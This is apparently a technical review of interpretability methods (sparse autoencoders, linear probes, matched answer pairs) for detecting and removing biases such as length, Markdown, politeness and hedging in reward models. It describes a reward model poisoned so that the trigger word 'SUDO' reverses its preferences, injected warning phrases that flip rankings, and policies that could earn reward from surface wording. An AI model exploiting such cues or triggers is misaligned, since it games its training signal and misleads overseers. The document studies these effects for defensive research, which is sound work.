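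With all 16,384 features, the good and bad solutions did not form separate clusters. Their silhouette score was 0.005, where 1 means tight, distinct clusters and 0 means none. With only the features that distinguished the two groups, the score rose to 0.79. But a simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the text, with no access to activations, also ranked an unseen good solution above an unseen bad one about 75% of the time. Nagilla and colleagues found that 99% of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, against 69% of the bad ones, and that the good ones were longer (a median of 1,211 words against 453). Length, the boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section were together enough to rank 70% of pairs correctly, though with a wide margin of error.

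The researchers conclude that their SAE mostly detected whether a solution was finished. An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups on that data, so they attribute the 0.79 score to fitting and testing on the same examples.

SAFER is better protected than this because it adjusts its pair scores for length, filters features by meaning and tests the ranking by retraining. The same lesson still applies to the reward models below, because a feature for "finished-looking solution" would greatly help a network predict which answer people preferred.

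### SARM and SparseRM

A reward model's score can be hard to decompose after training. Two groups instead built the decomposition into the model from the start, and both published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their design SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each of 50 million pieces of web text. They then throw away every layer above the middle one, put the SAE's encoder in their place and add a reward head that reads the feature activations:

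r = Σ wᵢzᵢ.

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the answer's final token and wᵢ is its weight. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on any answer. The sum is exact because SARM never reconstructs the hidden state, so there is no error term.

Preference training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss on about 80,000 comparisons. It freezes the encoder and updates the head and the layers below the encoder. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, SARM scored 73.6 overall, against 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 used as a judge. Most of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from the category of prompts with several equally good answers, and it was slightly behind on factuality and safety.

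The score dropped to 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer replaced the SAE encoder, so the pretrained features contribute something. The paper's ablations don't include the same halved Llama with an ordinary reward head, a comparison that would isolate how much legibility lowers the score.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 and counts how often each feature is active on chosen and on rejected answers. It keeps the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. For a new answer, it takes the dot product of the last token's hidden state with each of these 256 feature directions and feeds the results to a small neural network, which outputs the score. Only this network needs training, and about 1,000 labeled examples are enough. Its loss is max(0, γ − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))),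 which is zero once the chosen answer's score exceeds the rejected answer's by the margin γ.

SparseRM predicts preferences well, but so does almost anything else extracted from the same layer. The accuracies for Gemma 2 9B on three datasets are below.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
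| SAE activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions come within three points of the selected ones in accuracy, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the prediction depends on the named features.

Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more reliable than the whole hidden state on answers the policy writes itself. They used each reward model to filter training data for Gemma. The policy trained with SparseRM reached 79.9% on SafeRLHF, and the policy trained with the reward model that uses the whole hidden state reached 78.7%. The differences on the other two datasets were 0.9 and 0.3 points. The test sets had 1,000 examples, so differences this small could be due to chance.

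### Editing a weight

SARM's linear head makes it very easy to adjust how much a feature affects the score. Multiplying the feature's weight wᵢ by k changes an answer's score by (k − 1)wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's activation, so the score stays the same if the feature is inactive. For example, if a feature contributes 0.3 to an answer's score, multiplying its weight by five makes that contribution 1.5 and raises the score by 1.2.

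Zhang, Shi and colleagues used SAFER's ranking to find the feature most associated with safe answers in the benchmark RM-Bench. They then multiplied the feature's weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2. The scores of the chosen answers to safety prompts rose as a group, while all other scores, including those of the rejected answers to the same prompts, stayed about the same.

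The upward shift follows from the formula because, as with Nadaf's last-layer directions, any active feature with a positive weight would have produced one. It is more informative that so little else moved, which means that the feature picks out safe answers on a benchmark it wasn't selected on. This doesn't show whether the edited model makes better choices, since a score can rise without changing which answer scores highest.

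An edit like this also changes what a policy is rewarded for. At β = 0.1, adding 1.2 points to the reward of answers that activate the feature multiplies their odds under the optimal policy by e¹², or about 160,000. If the feature responds to the wording of a refusal as well as to safe conduct, the policy can get the extra reward with the wording alone.

SparseRM offers no such control. Its small network is nonlinear, so no single weight represents a feature. Its inputs also mix features because SAE directions overlap, so a hidden state can have a large dot product with the "negation" direction even when the negation feature is inactive.

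### What a legible head does about shortcuts

Nothing in either design keeps the reward model from relying on surface cues. SARM learns from the same kind of comparisons and with the same loss as other reward models, so features that track length or polish will get positive weights if they help predict people's choices.

Some of SARM's published features may respond to friendly sign-offs or boxed answers rather than to the topics in their labels. Feature 60427, with a weight of +0.000706, is labeled "Ethical considerations". One of its three example passages is advice about never requesting sensitive information by email, and another is an invitation to ask further questions. Feature 36785, "Guidance and support", also has a positive weight, and its examples include "Take care!" and another offer of more help. Feature 58353, "Calculations and programming", has two examples that end by announcing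 a boxed answer, much like the finished-looking solutions in Nagilla and colleagues' data. A few passages aren't enough to establish what a feature responds to. But if these features do reward sign-offs and boxed answers, someone reading only the labels would wrongly conclude that they reward ethics, support and mathematics.

SparseRM's features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raise the same doubt. Liu, Li and colleagues list "Concluding or summarizing statements" and "Negation or disagreement" among the features they take as evidence that the model judges correctness. But the true answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies something, so a reward model could do well on the set by favoring denials.

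In SARM, the encoder learned its features from the original Llama's activations, but the layers beneath it keep training afterwards, which can also change what activates a feature. If length helps predict preferences and no feature represents length, training can make a feature that represents something else respond to length too. GPT-4o labeled the features after training, so the labels aren't out of date, but the features may separate concepts less cleanly than they did originally. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both the "Calculations and programming" and "General advice" features.

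If an auditor spots the sign-off in feature 60427 and sets that feature's weight to zero, the model also loses whatever the feature contributed when an answer gave sound advice about privacy. Other features that respond to sign-offs keep their weights. The URL penalty survived the removal of five features, which shows how much of an effect can remain. If developers then retrain the model on the same comparisons, the loss will push the model to use the cue again through any features or weights that can still detect it.

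A legible head shows shortcuts when its labels are good, and it gives developers a way to try removing them that ordinary reward models lack. Neither the SAFER paper nor the SARM paper demonstrates that this removal works. *SteerRM* (2026) objects that both designs produce new reward models and do nothing to debias existing ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) adds that neither deals with scores that change when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning. For SARM, the missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could score answers with and without a friendly closing line, set the suspect weight to zero, and check whether the difference disappears and whether the model still prefers good advice to bad.

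## Matched answers that isolate formatting, wording and apparent correctness

A matched design runs two answers through the reward model that differ in only one cue, such as a friendly closing line. The difference in score measures how much the model rewards the cue, and the difference in a feature's activation shows whether that feature responds to the cue.

Ordinary preference pairs can't isolate a cue the way matched answers can. If the preferred answer is longer, more confident and more heavily formatted than the rejected one, a feature that is more active on it could be responding to any of the three. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes this point about length and confidence, and adds that a sparse decomposition alone doesn't determine which coordinate represents which attribute. Correlations over many answers have the same weakness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time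 Intervention* (2026) searches for biased neurons in a reward model by ranking neurons on how closely their activation tracks the amount of a cue, but a neuron that tracks the number of bullet points will usually track the number of words too.

Well-matched pairs are hard to make because a language model asked to change one property of a text tends to change others too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) mentions an earlier method that corrects for this by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that the unintended changes from rewriting are present in both texts and roughly cancel. Formatting is easier to isolate, since one can delete the markup without changing the words.

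### Deleting the Markdown

*SteerRM* had GPT-4.1 mini write a question and a Markdown answer, then strip out only the markup. It generated 1,000 pairs about code, mathematics, reasoning and everyday questions, and kept 500 after removing near-duplicates and failures. Fifty pairs were also checked by hand. The paper's sample pair, which gives advice on a surprise birthday party, isn't perfectly matched, because the plain version drops the words of the heading "Planning Tips" as well as the hash marks.

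They then ran both versions through a reward model and encoded its hidden states with public SAEs that have 131,072 features per layer. For each feature, they averaged the activation over the tokens of each text and subtracted the plain average from the Markdown average. Over the 500 pairs these differences have a mean m, which the paper calls strength, and a variance v, which is low when the feature is stable. After rescaling m and v to run from 0 to 1, they scored each feature by

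s = m/(v + ε),

where ε is a small constant. A feature with m = 0.8 and v = 0.4 scores about 2, and one with m = 0.5 and v = 0.1 scores about 5. A moderate response to every Markdown answer therefore beats a strong response to some of them.

A feature that fired only once, on a Markdown answer, has almost no variance, so the formula would rank it at the top if ε were tiny. The features printed in the paper do detect Markdown, so ε was presumably large enough to prevent this.

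The researchers kept the ten highest-scoring features across all the layers they searched. To score an answer, they encoded the hidden state at each affected layer, set the chosen features to zero, and replaced the original hidden state with the decoded result. Scoring this way takes 10–15% more computation.

Matched pairs can find features even when their labels are misleading. One feature fires on the double asterisks that mark bold text, but GPT-4o-mini had labeled it "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Another responds to emphasis markers but had a label about data structures and functions in programming. An auditor who searched the labels for "formatting" would have missed both.

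### Seven points on the Hard split

The test was RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer has fancier formatting on the Easy split, the two have similar formatting on Normal, and the incorrect answer has fancier formatting on Hard. A reward model that scores fancier formatting higher is therefore more accurate on Easy and less accurate on Hard. The table gives accuracy before and after zeroing the ten features.

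| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

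Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, while overall accuracy rose by less than half a point. This is roughly what reducing a bias should do, since some of the models' correct answers on Easy had come from the bias.

Most of the bias remained after the edit, which reduced the average gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to about 30. Some of the remaining gap may be due to length, because RM-Bench's styles also differ in how detailed the answers are. The six models are also not all independent, since QRM and URM were both built from versions of Skywork.

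Repeating the procedure on a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, with new pairs and SAEs made for Gemma, raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8% and left Normal accuracy almost unchanged (68.2% to 68.1%).

The study also tested the effect of politeness on 200 plain-text pairs about mathematics and code. When GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the incorrect answers, Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Zeroing features found with polite and less polite versions of the same answers brought it back to 66.0%. This gain amounts to only ten questions, so it is encouraging but weak evidence.

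### Using the base model's dictionary

The SAEs for the six main models were trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the language model from which all six descend, and were not retrained on reward-model activations. They reconstructed the reward models' hidden states reasonably well in layers 0–9, but the error grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, so the researchers searched only the first ten of the 32 layers.

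This affects one of the paper's main findings, that formatting features are concentrated in layers 1–3. Most of the 100 best candidates were in those layers, but the search couldn't have found any in the upper two-thirds of the network. One would also expect detectors for asterisks and hash marks to be in early layers. A feature for something like "well-organized answer" would more likely be in a later layer, closer to the score, and the study doesn't show whether one exists.

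*SteerRM* attributes the SAEs' poor reconstruction in later layers to reward-model training, which it says changed those layers most. But its appendix reports nearly the same reconstruction errors on the reward model and the original Llama. If so, the training can't be the main cause. Part of the increase would come from the size of the hidden state, which grows with depth in models like Llama and which the error measure doesn't adjust for.

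Reconstruction alone also changes the scores. When the researchers replaced a hidden state with its SAE reconstruction and zeroed nothing, the score moved by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. This is substantial, since a one-point gap between two answers corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The comparison would be unaffected if both answers in a pair moved by the same amount in the same direction, but the paper reports only absolute changes, which don't show whether they did. Subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original hidden state would avoid the problem.

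Reconstructing without zeroing anything and rerunning RM-Bench would show how much of the Hard gain comes from the reconstruction and how much from zeroing the features, but the paper doesn't include this control. It does include a test that helps, in which the researchers varied the number of pairs used to choose Skywork's ten features.

| Pairs used | Features shared with the 500-pair set | Change on Normal | Change on Hard |
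|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 of 10 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 | 10 of 10 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

All of these runs replaced hidden states with reconstructions, but only the larger sets of pairs produced a big gain on Hard, so reconstruction alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The gain also depends heavily on a few features, since swapping four of the ten reduced it from 9.2 points to 1.4. The paper describes the 100-pair result as comparable to the default, which is true of overall accuracy (70.6% against 71.5%) but not of Hard.

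### Shared detectors, different uses

The researchers next took the ten features they had found in Skywork and zeroed them in the other five Llama-based models. Hard accuracy rose in all five, by 1.3 to 28.4 points. They conclude that these models encode formatting in a shared way.

Overall accuracy, however, fell in four of the five. In Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy fell by ten points. Tulu 3 was then more accurate when the correct answer was the plain one, so the edit had turned a preference for formatting into a mild preference against it.

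All these models have the same detectors, but how much the score depends on them varies by model. The models were all built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is enough to explain the shared detectors. Finding one of these features in a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B would therefore show only that the policy detects the same thing as these models.

### Without the sparse autoencoder

*SteerRM* also uses the matched pairs without an SAE. It averages the difference between the Markdown and plain hidden states at each target layer, then subtracts that average from the hidden state of every answer. Skywork's Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, but its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and its Normal accuracy to 54.0%. Across the six models, overall accuracy dropped to between 47.6% and 59.5%. *SteerRM* takes this as proof that debiasing needs a sparse decomposition.

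I think the comparison is too weak for that conclusion.

 

Subtracting one fixed vector from both answers' activations doesn't change the difference between them, so at the last layer it would shift both scores equally (apart from normalization) and leave the comparison unchanged. In earlier layers, its effect on the comparison depends on how the later, nonlinear layers process it. The subtractions also accumulate, because each layer passes its edited state to the next. A fairer baseline would ablate the formatting direction at a single layer. Ablation removes more where there is more formatting.

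Zeroing SAE features has an advantage over the fixed vector because it removes nothing from a plain answer if the features are inactive on that answer.

A simpler alternative is to delete the Markdown from both answers before scoring them. The ten features mostly sit on markup tokens in the first few layers, so zeroing them has a similar effect but takes more work. The paper doesn't test this. SAEs may be more useful for politeness, since no simple rule can strip a courteous tone from a text.

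### Changes of wording that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses matched answers to look for problems that nobody has identified in advance. It starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly, applies three kinds of change that should not affect a person's preference, and keeps the cases where the model's preference reverses.

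For paraphrases, the researchers use gradients to find the five tokens in each answer that most affect the score, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those places. They repeat this until the preference flips, up to 15 times. For pattern injection, they append a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. The backdoor test uses a reward model that other researchers had poisoned during training so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

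On Anthropic's HH data, paraphrasing reversed 41% of the correct preferences of a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and injected phrases reversed 36%. For Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, paraphrasing reversed 53% and injected phrases reversed 76%. The trigger word reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences.

The study also uses TruthfulQA, but those results are harder to interpret than the HH results. Before any change, the Skywork model ranked only 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The labels may partly explain this, because the researchers marked generated answers as wrong when a similarity measure put them too far from a reference answer.

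### Finding and suppressing unstable features

For each pair, the researchers take the absolute difference between a feature's activations on the two answers. They average this difference across pairs and call the feature unstable if altering the text shifts the average by more than a threshold. Suppose the average difference is 0.1 for the original answers and 2.1 after the warning and endorsement are added. With a threshold of 1, the feature counts as unstable because the shift is 2.0.

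By this definition, any feature that detects the word "Warning" is unstable under pattern injection, whether or not it affects the score. Only an intervention can show which unstable features reverse the preference.

The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on each reward model's own activations, which avoids the mismatch in *SteerRM*. A small classifier using these features from layer 12 of the Skywork model distinguished paraphrased HH pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy. The same classifier using ordinary hidden states was 50.9% accurate, about the same as guessing. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, accuracy with SAE features fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had probably relied partly on GPT-4o's style.

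The comparison also favors the SAE for a reason that has little to do with interpretable features. The researchers average over tokens before classifying. An SAE sets weak activations to zero on each token before this averaging, so a strong response to one odd word remains detectable, whereas in ordinary hidden states it can be lost in the average. Testing a random layer with the same kind of cutoff would show how much of the advantage comes from this. The paper's extra baselines can't show it because they are all linear up to the averaging.

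To suppress features, they picked the 200 whose activation rose most in the altered texts and set them to almost zero. They also tried a trained correction, which adds a weighted sum of the SAE features to the score, with weights fitted to repair the altered pairs without affecting the original ones. The table shows the percentage of reversed preferences that each method restored in the poisoned model on HH.

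| Method | Paraphrase | Injected phrases | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, no SAE | 31.6 | 21.9 | 0.8 |
| 200 random SAE features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| 200 selected SAE features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Trained correction | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

The backdoor result is the most convincing. The selected features restored 95% of the preferences, compared with 14% for random features, and 95.6% of the unaltered pairs stayed correct. For injected phrases, the selected features still did clearly better than random ones.

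For paraphrases, zeroing the selected features did no better than zeroing random ones, which repaired a third of the pairs. Random features probably did this well because the paraphrasing stops as soon as the preference flips, leaving the two scores so close that almost any disturbance pushes some pairs back. Zeroing random features also made some correct preferences wrong, since only 85% of the unaltered pairs stayed correct. This experiment doesn't support the paper's idea that paraphrases exploit identifiable unstable features, though the idea may be right.

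Suppression can also make a reward model much less accurate. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, zeroing the features chosen for paraphrases cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while the trained correction left it at 83.0%. The correction also worked fairly well on warnings and endorsements with new wording, restoring 68.7% of the Skywork model's reversed preferences, compared with 81.3% for the wording it was fitted on.

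### Wrong steps with high scores

Matched pairs are much harder to make for apparent correctness. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) studies process reward models for mathematics without them. A policy proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and a search keeps the best. In one example, the reward model gives a score of 0.973 to a step asserting that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. By the paper's count, cases like this make up 49.5% of the system's errors.

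Researchers trained SAEs on two process reward models and split reasoning steps into those that were wrong but scored highly and all the others. They kept each feature whose mean activation differed between the two groups by more than four standard errors. With 10,000 steps in each group and a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.057 would be enough.

Matched pairs would avoid a problem with this grouping. Every step in the first group has a high score, while the second group includes low-scoring steps. Any feature that raises the score will therefore tend to be more active in the first group, even if it raises the score for good reasons.

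### Averaging a cue away

Song and colleagues correct the scores with the backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal statistics (unrelated to the backdoor triggers above). Let X be a step, Y its score and Z the presence of a misleading cue. The adjusted score is

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z]·P(Z = z),

summed over the values z that the cue can take. In words, score the step as if the cue were absent, score it again as if the cue were present, and average the two using how common the cue is overall.

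Here is an invented example in which 30% of all steps carry the cue, say a confident "therefore".

| Step | Score without cue | Score with cue | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, has the cue | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Correct, lacks the cue | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The wrong step's adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62. The adjustment reverses the original ranking, so the correct step now scores higher. In the actual method, Z is a feature's activation, so the researchers divide its range into bins. They set the feature to the middle of each bin, decode and score the result, and weight each score by the number of steps in that bin.

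If the cue adds the same amount to every step, the averaging raises all the adjusted scores equally, so zeroing the feature would give the same ranking. Zeroing would also have worked in the example, with 0.70 against 0.50. The formula matters only when the cue's effect depends on the rest of the step, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods.

Song and colleagues' causal label is also debatable. They treat the cue as a common cause of the step and its score, which may accurately describe how annotators produced the training labels. But when the reward model scores a finished step, the text determines the activation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* treats its bias neurons as mediators through which the text affects the score, which fits the computation better.

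The adjustment raised average accuracy across two reward models and three policies from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of reward model, policy and benchmark, by between 0.3 and 3.6 points. Intervening on the selected features lowered the scores of wrong but high-scoring steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the scores of other steps. Intervening on random features had almost no effect on either group.

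The features may not represent misleading cues. In the layer whose training the paper illustrates, about 3,600 features were active at a time, nearly as many as the hidden state has dimensions. The SAEs in the Markdown study averaged between 34 and 50 active features in the layers used. With so many active at once, each feature is unlikely to stand for a single idea.

The labels are also in doubt. The appendix presents two more solutions as examples of wrong steps with high scores, but both are correct as printed. One concerns the polynomial 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a, which has three positive roots whose base-2 logarithms sum to 5. The product of the roots is therefore 2⁵ = 32, and it also equals −a/8, so a = −256. The printed solution gets this answer, but the discussion describes a sign error and a final answer of 256, neither of which is in the solution. If many labels have this problem, some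 of the "misleading" features may be features of sound reasoning that scored well.

### Correct or merely complete

The opposite mistake is to treat a feature that detects form as one that detects good reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues trained an SAE on high- and low-reward solutions, and it mostly detected whether a solution was finished. Their method of choosing features resembles the group comparison in *Causal Reward Adjustment*.

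Nagilla and colleagues' controls suggest that completeness isn't the full explanation either. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, length alone separated good solutions from bad with a score of 0.60, while length, boxed answers and closed reasoning sections together scored 0.70. A classifier that counted words and phrases scored 0.84, and it still scored 0.83 after the researchers deleted the digits and the words that mark a final answer, so something else in the wording must differ between the groups.

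The kind of problem is one possible confound, because the selection did not pair good and bad solutions to the same problem. One of the two interpreted features fires on symbols and terms such as "theta" and "matrix", so it could separate the groups simply because one group had more algebra solutions.

Matched solutions could show whether a feature tracks completeness or correctness, though neither study ran this test. Each problem would have a correct solution and a copy with a single sign error carried through to the answer. Cutting both off before the final line would give two unfinished versions. A feature with activations of, say, 2.0 on both finished solutions and 0.3 on both unfinished ones tracks completeness. A feature whose activation drops with the sign error, whether or not the solution is finished, is a better candidate for correctness.

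## Linear probes for length, confidence and agreement with the user

Researchers can also fit a linear probe directly to matched answers, without a sparse autoencoder. In *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026), Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and three Stanford colleagues fit such probes for length, hedging, the position of an answer in a list, and agreement with the user. They test five reward models, of which DeBERTa dates from 2023 and the other four are recent. One of the recent models is from AllenAI and is based on Llama 3.1 8B. The other three are from the Skywork V2 series and are based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B.

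### From two averages to an edited score

Fein and colleagues run a reward model on answers with a cue and answers without it, and record the last-layer hidden state at the final token. They average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives the probe p, which they then remove from every hidden state:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

At α = 1 this is ordinary ablation, and a smaller α removes only part of the direction. To remove several cues at once, they first make the probes perpendicular to one another so that they don't subtract the same component twice.

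The paper calls the difference of means the strongest method for detecting concepts in the benchmark AxBench, but *AxBench* (2025) found no significant difference between that method, trained linear probes and ReFT-r1. All three detected concepts significantly better than ordinary SAEs.

As an invented example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers, which average (5, 5) for verbose answers and (2, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). If the reward head is η = (1, −0.5), the average verbose answer scores 2.5 and the average concise answer 1.5, a bonus of one point for verbosity.

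For the average verbose answer, p·h = 7, and subtracting 7p from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the average concise answer, p·h = 2, and subtracting 2p from (2, 1) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both now score 1.1, so the bonus is gone. In general, the edit multiplies the average bonus by 1 − α. At α = 0.5, half a point remains, and at α = 1.5, the bonus becomes a half-point penalty.

When the head is linear, one can make the same edit once, in the head's weights, because

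η·h′ = (η − α(η·p)p)·h.

In the example, the new head is (0.88, −0.66). The closer the cue's direction p is to the reward's direction η, the more of the reward the edit removes along with the cue. If p were perpendicular to η, the edit would change no scores. If p pointed exactly along η, the new head would be all zeros and every answer would get the same score.

### Length

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words), then had the model rewrite the correct one at greater length (477 words). The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after they removed the length direction.

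| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |

DeBERTa does no better than guessing when the solutions have similar lengths, so its 84% on verbose solutions comes from their length. The four newer models penalize verbosity. The paper suggests that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the older preference for long answers. The edit restores most of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models, but Skywork-Llama's two-point gain is not statistically significant.

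A penalty for padding isn't necessarily a flaw, since few people want a 477-word solution to a grade-school problem. Fein and colleagues use a narrower standard, that length alone should not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Even by that standard, the size of the penalty is uncertain, because a small model that expands a solution to nearly three times its length may add mistakes.

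The paper then applies the GSM8K probe to the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI's model and slightly in the three Skywork models. The paper interprets the increases as repairing the overcorrection. But these models' scores already rose with length on RewardBench 2, so the edit moved the correlations further from zero. A reward model can penalize padded arithmetic answers and still favor longer answers elsewhere, and a probe that fixes the first problem may make the second worse.

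### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use reward models. Fein and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, with a new probe in place of the GSM8K one. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each of 293 prompts, and they built the probe by comparing the two longest answers with the two shortest. The long and short answers were not otherwise matched, so the probe may also capture differences other than length.

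They measured the correlation between score and length among the 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts. Its average size across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. With an earlier method, which corrects for length using one relationship fitted across all prompts, the average was 0.12, even though the correlation over the pooled answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

The pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ because pooling mixes in differences between prompts. A request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a synonym, and the scores may differ for reasons unrelated to length. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one.

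The edit had little effect on answer quality. After an adjustment for length, the edited model's choices beat the original model's 51–54% of the time for four reward models. For AllenAI's model, they won 46% of the time, significantly below 50%.

On GSM8K, with another new probe, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average of the other four models stayed at about 69.4%. Those four models' scores barely correlated with length within a question before the edit (0.03 at most), so there was little to correct. For current reward models, this experiment shows that the edit does no harm on mathematics, but not that it helps.

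### Hedging and stated confidence

The hedging probe compares "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. On multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, the reward models ranked the correct answer above a direct wrong answer less often when the correct answer was hedged. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points in DeBERTa to 31 in Skywork-Qwen 0.6B. After the edit, hedging reduced accuracy by less than two points in every model, and slightly increased it in DeBERTa.

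The edit also made the models reward unnecessary hedging. On questions where a newer model ranked the correct answer first, it scored the direct version above the hedged version 85–100% of the time before the edit, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 56–77% of the time afterwards. A policy trained against such a model would often get a higher reward for hedging a correct answer.

The edited models kept some useful information. On every benchmark, they favored direct wording more often when they had ranked the correct answer first than when they had not. The worked example suggests why this is possible, since the projection removes the average effect of the hedge but not its variation from question to question.

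To test the probe on other text, Fein and colleagues took 257 pairs from RewardBench 2 in which the edit changed the preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40.

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favor "high" mainly on questions where it also ranks the correct answer first. The table gives the correlation between the label the model favors and whether it ranks the correct answer first, at several projection strengths.

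| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| AllenAI | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |

Full projection doubled the correlation in both Qwen-based models but cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based ones, where the confidence directions apparently carried useful information. At α = 1.5, the correlation almost disappeared in the four newer models. This fits the worked example, where too strong an edit turns a bonus into a penalty. A model that favors "low" on nearly every question is as uninformative as one that always favors "high". No single α suits all five models, so a developer needs labeled answers to choose α as well as to fit p.

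### What the edits do to the rest of the score

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 averaged 70.1% before any edit, 69.3% after removing the length direction and 70.1% after removing the hedging direction. The paper's statistical test treats a loss of less than five points as acceptable, which is a loose margin because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. Among the newer models, the largest loss from a single edit was 1.9 points, after removing the length direction from AllenAI's model.

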